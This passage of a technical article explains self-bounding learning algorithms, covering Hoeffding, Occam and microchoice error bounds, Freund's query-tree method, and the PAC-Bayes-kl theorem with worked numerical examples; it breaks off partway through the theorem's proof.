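# Self-bounding learning algorithms: training a classifier by minimising its own error bound

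## Error bounds, and what goes wrong when a classifier is chosen by one

A self-bounding learning algorithm learns a classifier from labelled examples and also outputs an upper bound on how often the classifier will err on new data. Yoav Freund introduced the term in 1998. Researchers have since developed the idea mostly with PAC-Bayes bounds, a family of theorems from statistical learning theory. Unlike Freund's, their algorithms usually search for the classifier with the lowest bound. A classifier is ordinarily tested on examples that were set aside and so cannot be used to train it. A bound computed from the training data would let every example be used for both training and testing.

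A formula that gives a valid error bound for a single classifier can be badly wrong for the best of a thousand, so whether the bound can be trusted depends on how the learner chose the classifier.

### Risk, and what a bound is a statement about

A classifier h takes an input x, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and returns a label. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction against the true label y on a scale from 0 to 1. The most common choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A loss can also count some mistakes as worse than others. In an example from the textbook *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026), a false fire alarm costs the alarm's owner 2,000 Danish kroner and a missed fire costs 3,000,000. Dividing both figures by 3,000,000 puts them between 0 and 1, as the formulas below require.

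The risk of h is its expected loss on a new example. Its empirical risk is its average loss on the n examples at hand:

R(h) = E[ ℓ(h(x), y) ]

R̂(h) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

With the 0-1 loss, R(h) is the probability that h errs, and R̂(h) is the fraction of the sample that it gets wrong. We can observe only the empirical risk, R̂(h), because we don't know the distribution that produces the examples. The i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption connects the two by requiring that the sample and any new examples be drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the only unverifiable assumption in the theory. If it fails, the guarantees no longer hold. Seldin's example is a language model that learns from The Wall Street Journal and is then applied to tweets.

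An error bound is a formula that computes from the sample a number intended to lie above the risk R(h). Some samples are misleading, so every bound comes with a confidence parameter δ, the largest allowed probability, over the draw of the sample, that the number falls below the risk. At δ = 0.05, the bound is true for at least 95% of the samples that could have been drawn. For any one sample it is either true or false, and we cannot tell which from the sample. The risk of a fixed classifier does not vary with the sample, but its empirical risk does. Seldin therefore advises reading a bound as a statement about the empirical risk, that with probability at least 1 − δ it does not understate the risk by more than a certain amount.

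### One classifier, fixed before the data

Take a single classifier h, settled before anyone looks at the sample. Its losses on the n examples are then n independent draws of a quantity between 0 and 1 whose mean is R(h). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, puts the probability that such an average falls short of its mean by ε or more at no more than exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

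R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For 100 examples and δ = 0.05 the added term is about 0.12. For 10,000 examples it is about 0.012.

In practice, this is used as a held-out bound. The learner splits the data, trains on one part, and applies the formula to the other. Since the held-out examples played no part in training, the classifier counts as fixed with respect to them. With the 0-1 loss, the number of held-out errors follows a binomial distribution exactly, which allows a tighter bound than Hoeffding's. This exact binomial bound, which Langford traces to Clopper and Pearson in 1934, is the largest error rate p at which k or fewer errors in n examples would still have probability at least δ. Langford uses the example of a classifier that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. With δ = 0.1 shared between an upper and a lower bound, Hoeffding's formula places its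 risk between 0.26 and 0.50, and the exact calculation between 0.30 and 0.47. The difference matters most for good classifiers. At δ = 0.05, a classifier that makes no errors on 100 held-out examples has an upper bound of 0.12 from Hoeffding and about 0.03 from the binomial.

Langford calls the binomial bound "essentially, perfectly tight" because it fails on exactly a fraction δ of samples when the classifier's true error is large enough. Its drawback is that it requires withholding examples from training. He points out that for some combinations of problem and learning algorithm, training on those examples would have reduced the true error from 0.5 to 0.

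### A thousand coin flips

Suppose now that the learner has 1,000 classifiers to choose from, and that each labels inputs by tossing its own fair coin, so each has a risk of 0.5. On a sample of 100 examples, a typical classifier makes about 50 errors, but the best of the thousand makes about 34. For that classifier, Hoeffding's bound at δ = 0.05 is about 0.46, which is false because the true risk is 0.5. The sharper binomial formula gives about 0.43, which is even further below the true risk.

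Hoeffding's formula gives a number below 0.5 for any classifier that makes 37 errors or fewer. A particular coin-tosser makes that few errors on about 0.6% of samples, well within the 5% allowed. But the probability that at least one of the thousand does so is above 99%, and a learner who picks the classifier with the fewest errors will then pick one of these.

The derivation relies on the losses being independent draws with mean R(h). This holds for a classifier fixed in advance, but not for one chosen by its performance on the same sample, because replacing a few of the examples would probably have led to a different choice. Seldin stresses that calling some of the data a "test set" does not prevent this problem. If a practitioner tests a nearest-neighbour classifier, dislikes the result, tests a neural network on the same examples and keeps the network because its test error is lower,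 they have selected on the test set, and the network's test error is no longer an unbiased estimate of its risk.

### Paying for the choice

The repair is to ask for a uniform bound, one that holds for all the candidates at once. With M candidates, allow each of them a failure probability of δ/M. The probability that any bound fails is at most the sum of the individual probabilities (this is the union bound, and it needs no assumption about how the classifiers' errors depend on one another), so the total stays within δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every candidate h,

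R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(M/δ) / 2n ).

For the coin flips, the added term grows from 0.12 to 0.22, and the bound for the winner becomes about 0.56. This bound holds but is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing better than guessing. That is the right result here, because there was nothing to learn.

The number of candidates enters the bound only through its logarithm, so the added term grows slowly. Choosing among a million coin flips instead of a thousand would raise it from 0.22 to 0.29. With 10,000 held-out examples, it is 0.016 for ten finalists and 0.012 for a single one. But the bound is too loose to be useful for very rich classes. Seldin gives the example of predicting from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day, with 2n students, a sample of n, and every possible rule available. Some rule fits the sample perfectly, but it can only guess for students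 outside the sample, who make up at least half, so its expected risk is at least 1/4. There are 2²ⁿ rules, so the union bound adds more than 0.8 however large n is.

Nothing obliges the learner to share out δ equally. Give each classifier a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of δ·P(h). The same argument then yields the Occam bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h,

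R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln( 1 / (P(h)·δ) ) / 2n ).

If ten of the thousand classifiers look promising in advance, they can share half of the total weight while the other 990 share the rest. At n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the term then drops from 0.22 to 0.17 for each of the ten and rises only to 0.23 for the others, so a good guess tightens the bound much more than a bad one loosens it. The weights can also be based on description length. If each classifier has a description of b bits in some language fixed beforehand, and no description is a prefix of another, then P(h) = 2⁻ᵇ is a valid choice, and classifiers with shorter descriptions get tighter bounds.

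The weights must be fixed before the learner sees the sample. Someone who gave the winning coin-tosser a weight of 1 after it had won would be back at 0.46. In Langford's rain example, if the 100 days are training data and the forecaster gave "always no rain" a weight of 0.1 beforehand, the exact upper bound rises from 0.47 to 0.51.

The union bound is not wasteful in general. For any weights, Langford constructs learning problems on which the exact binomial form of the Occam bound fails with probability at least δ − δ², so no one can tighten it appreciably without further information. Such information often exists, though. If all the candidates were copies of one classifier, the bound for a single classifier would be correct, but the union bound does not account for such overlap. PAC-Bayes bounds exploit this overlap by certifying a weighted mixture of classifiers.

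### Choosing by a bound

A learner may choose a classifier by minimising a uniform bound, because when such a bound holds on a given sample, it holds for every candidate, however the learner picks among them. A bound for one fixed classifier can't be used this way. Langford describes the difference as a protocol between a "Learner" and a sceptical "Verifier". Under the held-out bound, the Learner must commit to a classifier before the test examples appear. Under the Occam bound, the Learner must commit only to the weights beforehand, and it is then "legal" to choose a classifier by looking at its weight and its errors together, so the Learner can pick the one with the smallest bound. With the weights above, a favourite that makes 36 errors has a bound of 0.53 and an outsider that makes 34 has a bound of 0.57, so minimising the bound selects the favourite despite its two extra errors.

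The earliest rule of this kind is structural risk minimisation. Vapnik presented it in the early 1990s, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, as one of two principles of learning. The other, empirical risk minimisation, takes the classifier with the lowest average loss on the sample. In structural risk minimisation, the learner arranges the classifiers into families, each containing the one before. The families may be infinite, so the penalty depends on their VC dimension rather than their size. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way. A finite sample has only finitely many labellings, and the union bound in effect runs over those. As the families grow, the lowest empirical risk falls and the penalty rises. Their sum, which Vapnik called the guaranteed risk, typically falls and then rises, and the learner stops at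 its minimum.

Seldin counts 2^(2^d) binary decision trees of depth d and divides a total weight of 1/2^(d+1) equally among them. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 examples, the penalty is about 0.08 for a tree of depth 3 and about 0.31 for one of depth 8. The deeper tree's error on the sample must therefore be about 23 percentage points lower than the shallower tree's for its error bound to be the smaller of the two.

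### Two meanings of "self-bounding"

Freund (2000) argues in *Self bounding learning algorithms* that bounds fixed before the data arrive are almost always far too pessimistic, because they allow for every classifier in the class under every possible distribution. His example is C4.5, a standard program that grows a decision tree by repeatedly choosing the best-looking split. If one split is clearly the best at every step, a different sample would almost certainly have led to the same tree, so it makes little sense for the bound to allow for all the other trees. He proposes computing the bound after the data arrive, from the data and the behaviour of the particular algorithm. He defines a self-bounding algorithm as one that outputs a classifier together with a reliable upper bound on its error. The algorithm is sound if, for every distribution, sample size and δ, the probability of drawing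 a training sample for which the bound is false is at most δ.

That definition doesn't require the algorithm to make the bound small. Freund's general construction runs the original learner unchanged and then computes a bound for the resulting hypothesis. In his thesis, *Quantitatively Tight Sample Complexity Bounds*, Langford also presents procedures that leave the final hypothesis alone, but he adds that a learner could use the current bound to decide when to stop, which goes partway towards the later usage.

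In the PAC-Bayes literature, the bound has become the training objective. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote*, credit the notion of self-bounding to Freund and apply it to methods whose training explicitly minimises a generalisation bound, in a line of work running from 2003 to 2026. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms*, found that minimising a valid bound directly gave useful certificates for weighted votes. Earlier methods minimised an estimate computed on the sample, and the valid bound calculated afterwards could be vacuous. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) includes "non-vacuous" in its definition and identifies the certificate with the bound that the algorithm optimised. Freund's notion of soundness is weaker on this point, since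 an algorithm that always output a bound of 1 would satisfy it. Both usages require the bound to be valid. A learner who picked among the thousand coin flips by minimising Hoeffding's formula would not meet this requirement, because the resulting 0.46 is not a bound on the risk of the one chosen.

Self-bounding learning algorithms are different from the "self-bounding functions" of concentration theory, which are functions of many independent variables whose sensitivity to each variable is limited by the function's own value.

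"Self-certified" is a newer and more demanding term than "self-bounding". *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021) applies it to a method that uses all the available data to output both a predictor and "a reasonably tight risk certificate that is valid on unseen data". The training objective and the certificate need not be the same number. In that paper, training minimises a bound on a smooth surrogate loss, and a separate calculation afterwards certifies the 0-1 loss. A follow-up, *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021), proposes that a tight certificate should have the same order of magnitude as the best test error reported for the dataset. By that standard, a certificate of 0.4 for a two-class classifier that errs on 2% of test examples is far from tight, although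 it beats guessing.

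## Freund's query tree and the microchoice bound

To turn his point about C4.5 into a bound, Freund needed to define a clearly best split and to work out, from a single sample, which other trees the program could have grown. He did both in a paper presented at the Conference on Computational Learning Theory in 1998, for any learning algorithm that works from summary statistics of its data.

### Learning from summary statistics

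In a model of learning that Kearns introduced in 1993, the learner never sees individual examples. It submits statistical queries, which are yes-or-no questions about a labelled example, and receives an estimate of the probability that the answer is yes. For example, a query might ask whether feature 7 is present and the label is positive. Freund computes every estimate from the same n training examples, as the fraction for which the answer is yes. C4.5 fits this model because, to choose a split, it needs only the fraction of examples with each label that each candidate split would send to each branch.

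Freund also requires the learner to be deterministic and to work with finite sets of queries and classifiers. The same answers then always produce the same classifier, so a new sample can change the classifier only by changing the answers. Large changes are unlikely when the sample is large. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a given answer, estimated from n examples, is more than α away from the true probability is at most 2·exp(−2nα²). For 10,000 examples and α = 0.025, that is less than one in 100,000.

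### The query tree

The query tree contains every possible run of the learner in which each answer lies within α of the truth. Its root is the learner's first query. Each branch leads to the state the learner enters after one of the permitted answers, and each leaf is a classifier the learner outputs. If a query has a true probability of 0.90 and α is 0.02, the tree has branches only for answers between 0.88 and 0.92.

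Let Q be the number of different queries in the tree and H the number of different classifiers at its leaves. Freund's first theorem states that for any α and ε, the classifier h that the learner outputs satisfies

Pr[ |R(h) − R̂(h)| > ε ] ≤ 2Q·exp(−2nα²) + 2H·exp(−2nε²).

The term with Q bounds the probability that the run leaves the tree. A union bound over the tree's queries is enough, because a run that starts at the root and receives only accurate answers never reaches any other query. If the run stays in the tree, it outputs one of the H classifiers at the leaves, and the term with H comes from a union bound over them. Both union bounds are valid because the tree depends on the learner and the distribution but not on the sample.

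Decision trees show how much this can tighten the bound. The quality of a split is a continuous function of the answers, so if no two splits tie, some α is small enough that errors of that size never change a split, and H is 1. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ trees of depth 3. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the union bound over all of them adds a penalty of 0.046 to the empirical risk. Growing one of these trees takes seven splits, with 100 candidate features for each and four fractions to compute per candidate, or 2,800 queries. If half of δ covers inaccurate answers, α is 0.025. If every winning split still wins when all the answers are off by as much as α, only one tree is possible, and the other half of δ gives a penalty of 0.015.

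The condition is harder to meet further down the tree. The answers are fractions of the whole sample, and a node at the third level typically receives about a quarter of it. A perfect split there can lower the tree's error by at most 0.125, so the gaps between candidate splits are smaller than at the root.

### Building the tree from the sample

The learner can't construct the query tree directly because it depends on the true probabilities, and Freund points out that finding those would be harder than the original learning problem. He instead builds a larger tree from the sample. When an observed answer is within α of the truth, every value within α of the truth lies within 2α of the observed answer. In the example above, an observed answer of 0.89 gives the interval from 0.85 to 0.93, which contains the interval from 0.88 to 0.92. The procedure therefore computes each query's answer on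 the sample and follows every branch within 2α of it, including at nodes that the actual run never visited. If the sample's answers are within α of the truth for all the queries in the true tree, the new tree contains the true one. Its counts of queries and classifiers may then be too large, which loosens the bound, but they can't be too small.

It remains to choose α. It must be large enough to cover all Q queries, while Q itself depends on α. Freund's general algorithm, SB-ESQ (for "encapsulated statistical query", his name for this kind of learner), settles on a value by iteration:

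1. Run the learner as usual and record its classifier h and the empirical risk R̂(h).
2. Let Q be the number of queries that the learner could ever make, and set α = √( ln(4Q/δ) / 2n ).
3. Build the tree from the sample with intervals of ±2α, count its queries, and recompute α from the new count. Repeat until the count stops falling.
4. Count the classifiers H in the last tree and output the bound R̂(h) + √( ln(4H/δ) / 2n ).

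In the decision-tree example there are about 2.6 million possible queries, so the first α is 0.031 and each split must stay the same under errors of up to 0.062. If they all do, the next count is 2,800, α drops to 0.025, and the loop ends with the penalty of 0.015. The loop always ends because the count is a whole number that never rises. Stopping it early still gives a valid but looser bound.

Freund proves that SB-ESQ's bound fails with probability at most δ, whatever the distribution, even though its loop adjusts α by looking at the sample. The proof compares this loop with the same loop run on the true query tree, using the true probabilities. That second loop ends at a value α* that depends only on the learner, the distribution, n and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the sample's answer to every query in the true tree at α* is within α* of the true answer. On such samples, α in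 the real loop never falls below α*. Both loops start at the same value, and as long as the real α is at least α*, the tree built from the sample contains the true tree. Its query count is then at least as high, so the next α is also at least α*. The final tree therefore includes every classifier in the true tree, and H is not an undercount. The remaining δ/2 covers the possibility that one of those classifiers has a misleading empirical risk.

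The result is never worse than the plain union bound with δ/2 in place of δ, but the improvement varies widely. A learner that measures the error of every candidate and keeps the best has to query all of them, so Q cannot shrink, but H counts only the candidates whose observed error is within 4α of the lowest. For the thousand coin-tossers and 100 examples, α is 0.24, which rules out no candidates, and the bound is slightly looser than before. With 10,000 examples, and 990 of the thousand candidates clearly worse than the other ten, the penalty falls from 0.023 to 0.018. The gain is small because the number of candidates enters through a logarithm. Freund expected larger gains for programs like C4.5, which use the answers to early queries to choose later ones.

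### The cost, and a search with two pools

Freund calls the computation for SB-ESQ infeasible in most cases. Most nodes have more than one child, so the query tree grows exponentially with the number of queries. In the case with 10,000 examples, an interval of ±2α around one observed answer contains about 1,000 possible values, and the learner makes 2,800 queries.

Freund gives a method that needs less computation for learners that search step by step through similar classifiers. The candidates form a graph whose edges join classifiers that are likely to have similar errors, such as neural networks whose weights, rounded to a grid, differ by one grid step. Beam search starts at one node and keeps a pool of explored candidates. At each step it adds the neighbours of every candidate whose error is within a set tolerance of the best so far, and after a fixed number of steps it returns the best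 candidate. With a tolerance of zero, this is steepest descent, which includes ordinary batch training of a neural network with rounded weights as a special case.

Freund's InOut algorithm runs the beam search normally, then repeats it with two pools. The inner pool contains only classifiers that the search would explore on every sample whose error estimates are accurate. The outer pool contains all those that it would explore on at least one such sample. To ensure this, InOut uses a strict cutoff to decide which members of the inner pool to expand and a lenient one for the outer pool. It then uses the size of the outer pool in place of Q, and the number of its members with a low enough observed error in place of H. Because InOut tracks two pools per step instead of an exponential number of possible ones, its running time is close to the learner's, but its bound is coarser than the one SB-ESQ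 would give.

Freund illustrates what InOut could achieve with a search of t steps over a grid of classifiers with d weights. The search could reach (2t + 1)^d grid points, so the union bound's penalty grows with the square root of d. But the search may follow a single path, where each point has one better neighbour and all the others are worse by at least some margin. If α is small compared with that margin, InOut's penalty depends only on the length of the path. For 100 weights, 50 steps and 10,000 examples, it would be 0.02, compared with 0.15 for the union bound.

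The example is less favourable to InOut than it looks. InOut computes its first α from the number of reachable grid points, just as the union bound does, so with 10,000 examples α also starts at 0.15. The margin can be at most 0.02, because the point the search has just left is one of the neighbours that must be worse by the margin, so the error must fall by at least that much at each of the 50 steps. Reducing α even to 0.02 would take nearly 600,000 examples, and by then the union bound's penalty is also 0.02. Freund could not characterise the cases in which InOut gives good bounds. He reported no experiments and wrote that they were needed.

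### Dividing δ along the path

*Microchoice Bounds and Self Bounding Learning Algorithms* (Langford and Blum, 1999) shows how to compute a bound with much less computation by looking only at the choices that the learner actually made. Many algorithms build a classifier through a sequence of small choices, each from a short list of options that depends only on the earlier choices. All the possible sequences form a tree. Before any data arrive, the method divides δ equally among the branches at the root, then divides each branch's share equally among its own branches, and so on down to the leaves. A classifier at the end of a path through choice sets C₁, …, C_d is thus assigned a failure probability of δ / (|C₁| · … · |C_d|), where |Cᵢ| is the number of options in the i-th set.

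This is the Occam bound with the weights P(h) = 1 / (|C₁| · … · |C_d|), so with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ( ln(1/δ) + Σᵢ ln|Cᵢ| ) / 2n ).

For a classifier that makes no errors on the sample, the bound is sharper:

R(h) ≤ ( ln(1/δ) + Σᵢ ln|Cᵢ| ) / n.

The weights for the whole tree are defined in advance, but the learner needs only the weight of its own classifier. It can calculate this by counting the options at each choice it makes. The learning algorithm does not have to change.

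Langford and Blum's first example is a greedy algorithm that learns an OR of features, such as "positive if feature 3 or feature 41 is present". At each step it adds the feature that covers the most positive examples while covering no negative ones, or it halts. With 100 features, the first choice is among 101 options, the next among 100, and so on. Suppose the algorithm picks five features and makes no errors on 1,000 examples. At δ = 0.05 their formula bounds the risk at about 0.026, while the union bound over all 2¹⁰⁰ possible ORs gives 0.072. Strictly, the decision to halt is a sixth choice, among 96 options, and without it the weights would sum to more than 1. Counting it raises the microchoice bound to 0.031, which is less than half the union bound.

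The microchoice bound loses its advantage as the OR gets longer. With 14 features the two bounds are about equal, and with 50 the microchoice bound is 0.22, three times the standard one. Langford and Blum suggest computing both at δ/2 and reporting the smaller, which adds only ln 2 divided by 1,000, or 0.0007, to each bound.

The bound is loose partly because the same five features can enter the OR in 120 different orders, and each order has its own leaf with its own share of δ. Adding the 120 shares would lower the bound from 0.031 to 0.026. Langford and Blum deliberately don't do this, because they want a weight that the learner can calculate from its own path alone.

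Dividing δ equally among the options at each step amounts to assuming that they are equally likely. Langford and Blum show that for classifiers with no training errors, the weights that make the bound smallest on average are the probabilities with which the algorithm outputs each classifier, which again depend on the unknown distribution. A user with some idea of which choices are likely can give those choices a larger share of δ, provided that the rule for dividing it is fixed before the data are seen.

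### Leaving out the choices that the data rule out

The basic microchoice bound still allows for options that had no real chance of being chosen. To remove them, Langford and Blum combine it with Freund's intervals. At the i-th choice on its path, the learner has some remaining supply of δ. It sets aside a fraction 1/(i + 1) of this supply for the event that the statistical query behind the choice gets an inaccurate answer, and uses the amount set aside to compute α. It then counts only the options that would follow from answers within 2α of the observed one, and divides the rest of the supply among these. The fractions left after each step, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, multiply out to 1/(d + 1) after d choices. The sum in the bound becomes

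ln(1/δ) + ln(d + 1) + Σᵢ ln|Ĉᵢ|,

where Ĉᵢ is the reduced set of options. The proof resembles Freund's: on all but a fraction δ of samples, the supply left at the end of the observed path is no greater than it would have been in the tree built from the true probabilities. But the algorithm never constructs the tree. It follows one path and counts the options along it.

Most decisions compare the answers to many queries, so Langford and Blum let one node of the tree hold a batch of queries and divide the amount set aside among them. With a single query per node, the learner would have to branch on every possible value of every answer to remember it until the comparison. With 100 features and 200 possible values each, one split would need 200¹⁰⁰ branches.

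In their example of a favourable case, one feature is identical to the label and the others are coin flips. The right decision tree makes three choices: the split at the root and the two labels below it. With 100 features, these add 13.9 to the sum in the basic version. Given enough examples, the adaptive version finds only one plausible option for each choice and adds only ln 4, or 1.4. On 1,000 examples, the bound for a tree with no errors would fall from 0.017 to 0.004.

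In less tidy problems, the extra ln(d + 1) adds little, but the options near the leaves of a decision tree are hard to rule out because so few examples reach them. Langford and Blum therefore expected better results from setting aside less of δ for queries at deep nodes. Freund's bound counts distinct queries and classifiers, so it is tighter than theirs when many paths lead to the same query or classifier, but theirs can take exponentially less computation. Merging neighbouring levels of choices into larger sets moves their bound towards Freund's, if the merged sets can be enumerated.

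### Pruning a tree by its bound

Programs such as C4.5 grow a large tree and then prune it, using a rule of thumb to judge which branches fit noise and replacing those with leaves. The basic microchoice bound provides a pruning criterion with a guarantee. It applies to a pruned tree as if the algorithm had grown it directly, because each tree's share of δ was fixed before the data arrived. Langford and Blum propose pruning a node whenever the increase in empirical risk is smaller than the reduction in the penalty.

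For a tree on 100 features with three splits and four leaves, the root has 102 options (any feature, or either label), the two nodes below it have 101 each, and the leaves have 100 each. With 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.133. Replacing one of the lower splits with a leaf lowers it to 0.114. The learner should make this replacement if it adds fewer than 19 errors on the training set.

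The bound is now a training objective, although the learner minimises it over only the prunings of one tree. The basic bound allows this because it holds for all trees at once. The theorem for the adaptive version does not allow it, because it covers only the classifier that the algorithm outputs when run as specified. If a learner used the adaptive bound to pick a different tree afterwards, the theorem might not cover that tree.

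A bound with a square root over the whole tree is awkward to minimise, because whether to keep a branch on the left depends on the size of the tree on the right. In a tree of about 100 nodes, the cut described above would lower the penalty by only 0.005, so it would be worthwhile only if it added fewer than five errors. Mansour and McAllester's *Generalization Bounds for Decision Trees* gives a bound that adds up separate penalties for the subtrees below the top of the tree, each weighted by the fraction of the sample that reaches it. For a given top section, the learner can then optimise each subtree on its own. The new penalty is also smaller for some lopsided trees. Where the old one is √s, with s = (ln 2)·(description length in bits) / 2n, the new one can come close to s. For s = 0.04, that is 0.04 instead of 0.2. Unlike Freund's bound, the new bound depends on the tree and the sample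 but not on the algorithm that grew the tree.

### Infinite choice sets, and what remained open

The theorems of Freund and of Langford and Blum require a finite list of options at every step. The perceptron, a classic algorithm for linear classifiers, has no such list. It starts with a weight vector of zero, picks a misclassified training point at random, adds the point to the weights if its label is positive or subtracts it if negative, and repeats. The point could lie anywhere in a continuous space, so no option would receive a positive share of δ.

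Gat (2003) solves this in *A Microchoice Bound for Continuous-Space Classification Algorithms* by imagining a second sample as large as the first. If the combined 2n points are known, but not which half is the training set, each correction is a choice among at most 2n alternatives, one for each misclassified point. A microchoice bound then limits how far the error rates on the two halves can differ, and a standard lemma converts this into a bound on the risk. The second sample need not be collected, because the calculation allows for the worst possible one.

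Dividing δ equally among up to 2n alternatives would add as much as ln(2n) to the sum for every correction. Gat instead ranks the alternatives at random and gives the alternative ranked r a share of 2⁻ʳ. The perceptron takes the highest-ranked alternative that belongs to the training half. About half of the alternatives do, so the chosen one ranks second on average, and each correction adds about 1.4, however large the sample is. For a fixed limit on the number of corrections, the penalty therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, whereas equal shares would leave an extra factor of √(ln n). A perceptron that makes 500 corrections would still add about 700 to the sum, so the penalty is small only when there are many more examples than corrections.

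Langford and Blum note that Pedro Domingos also developed approximately self-bounding algorithms in 1998, the year of Freund's paper. There is little evidence of how these bounds perform on real data. Langford later compared a microchoice bound computed on the whole training set with a held-out bound that kept back 20% of the data. The microchoice bound was sometimes better on the smaller datasets, and it was never vacuous. Langford and Blum ended their paper by asking whether the approach could be useful for commonly used learning algorithms, and no large experiment has answered that.

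Freund saw a more basic weakness in counting classifiers. An algorithm might reach many classifiers that make almost the same predictions, and each would enlarge H as much as a completely different one. He suggested replacing the size of H with a better measure of its complexity. He also suspected that a majority vote over all the classifiers an algorithm could have reached would have a lower risk than the single one it returned.

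## The PAC-Bayes theorem: one bound for every posterior

PAC-Bayes bounds certify a probability distribution over classifiers instead of counting classifiers, which Freund saw as the weakness of his own bound. A learner that finds many classifiers about equally good can spread its weight over all of them, and the bound adds a penalty only for the selection the learner does make. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a label for guarantees that hold with high probability whatever distribution produced the data. "Bayes" refers to Bayesian statistics, which also works with a prior and a posterior.

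### Two distributions and a randomised classifier

The learner begins with a prior P, a probability distribution over classifiers chosen without the data used in the bound. After seeing the data, it chooses a posterior Q, another distribution over the same classifiers. In Bayesian statistics, the prior and the data determine the posterior through Bayes' rule. In PAC-Bayes, as Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out, the prior is only a reference distribution and the posterior can be any distribution. The bound still holds if the prior is poor, but it is looser.

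The bound applies to the Gibbs classifier, which draws a fresh classifier from Q for each prediction. Its risk and empirical risk are averages over Q:

R(Q) = E_{h∼Q}[ R(h) ]

R̂(Q) = E_{h∼Q}[ R̂(h) ]

If Q gives weight 0.7 to a classifier with risk 0.10 and weight 0.3 to one with risk 0.20, the Gibbs classifier has risk 0.13. It may label the same input differently on two occasions.

The charge for moving from P to Q is the KL divergence,

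KL(Q‖P) = E_{h∼Q}[ ln( Q(h) / P(h) ) ],

with densities in place of probabilities for continuous families. It is zero when Q equals P, positive otherwise, and infinite if Q gives weight to classifiers that P excludes. If P is uniform over 1,000 classifiers and Q is uniform over 100 of them, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3. Putting all the weight on one classifier costs ln 1,000, or 6.9. Seldin compares VC bounds to an all-you-can-eat buffet, where customers pay at the entrance, and PAC-Bayes bounds to a restaurant where they pay on leaving for the dishes they took.

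Continuous families work in the same way. Suppose a classifier has many real-valued weights and the prior gives each one an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the posterior keeps σ but moves the means to a vector m, the divergence is ‖m‖²/2σ². Moving the means of 10,000 weights by 0.2σ each gives a divergence of 200, and so does moving a single mean by 20σ. But halving the standard deviation of all 10,000 weights would add about 3,200, and the divergence grows without limit as the posterior shrinks to a point.

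### The theorem and the certificate it gives

The theorem measures the gap between empirical risk and risk with the binary kl, the KL divergence between two coin flips with probabilities p and q:

kl(p‖q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ).

This is zero when p = q and grows as q moves away from p in either direction. Now fix a prior P and a confidence parameter δ, and draw n independent examples. For any loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, for all posteriors Q at once,

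kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

This is the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem. The learner can compute everything in it except R(Q). If K is the right-hand side, the certificate is the largest q for which kl(R̂(Q)‖q) is at most K. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural networks* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) writes this as kl⁻¹(R̂(Q), K). There is no formula for this inverse, but bisection finds it because kl(p‖q) increases as q rises above p.

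With n = 10,000, a Gibbs classifier with an empirical risk of 0.05, a divergence of 200 and δ = 0.05, ln(2√n/δ) = ln 4,000 = 8.3, and K = 208.3/10,000 = 0.0208. The certificate lies between 0.05 and 1. At the midpoint, 0.525, the kl is 0.54, far above K, so 0.525 replaces 1 as the upper end of the interval. The next three midpoints, 0.288, 0.169 and 0.109, are also too high, and 0.080 is too low. After 20 halvings, the interval is about a millionth wide. Its upper end is never below the exact answer, so it can safely be reported as the bound on the risk, which is about 0.107.

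The theorem also bounds the risk from below, because the kl grows as the risk moves away from the empirical risk in either direction. In this example the risk is at least 0.017.

If Q had stayed at the prior, with the same empirical risk, the certificate would have been 0.059. Most of the distance between 0.05 and 0.107 is therefore the charge for the divergence of 200. That charge depends on the empirical risk. With the same K, the certificate for a Gibbs classifier that makes no errors on the sample is 0.021, and for one with an empirical risk of 0.5 it is 0.601. A cruder version of the theorem follows from Pinsker's inequality, kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(q − p)²:

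R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √(K/2).

This has the same shape as Hoeffding's bound, and it adds 0.102 whatever the empirical risk. For the example it gives 0.152.

### Why the theorem holds

Take a single classifier h with risk r, and consider the quantity exp( n·kl(R̂(h)‖r) ). It equals 1 when the empirical risk matches the risk and becomes enormous when they are far apart, but large gaps are so rare that its average over samples is at most 2√n. With the 0-1 loss, the probability of k errors in n examples is C(n,k)·rᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of n. When there are k errors, the quantity equals

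(k/n)ᵏ (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / ( rᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ).

As *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) sets out, the factors containing r cancel when the two expressions are multiplied. What remains is

Σₖ C(n,k) (k/n)ᵏ (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

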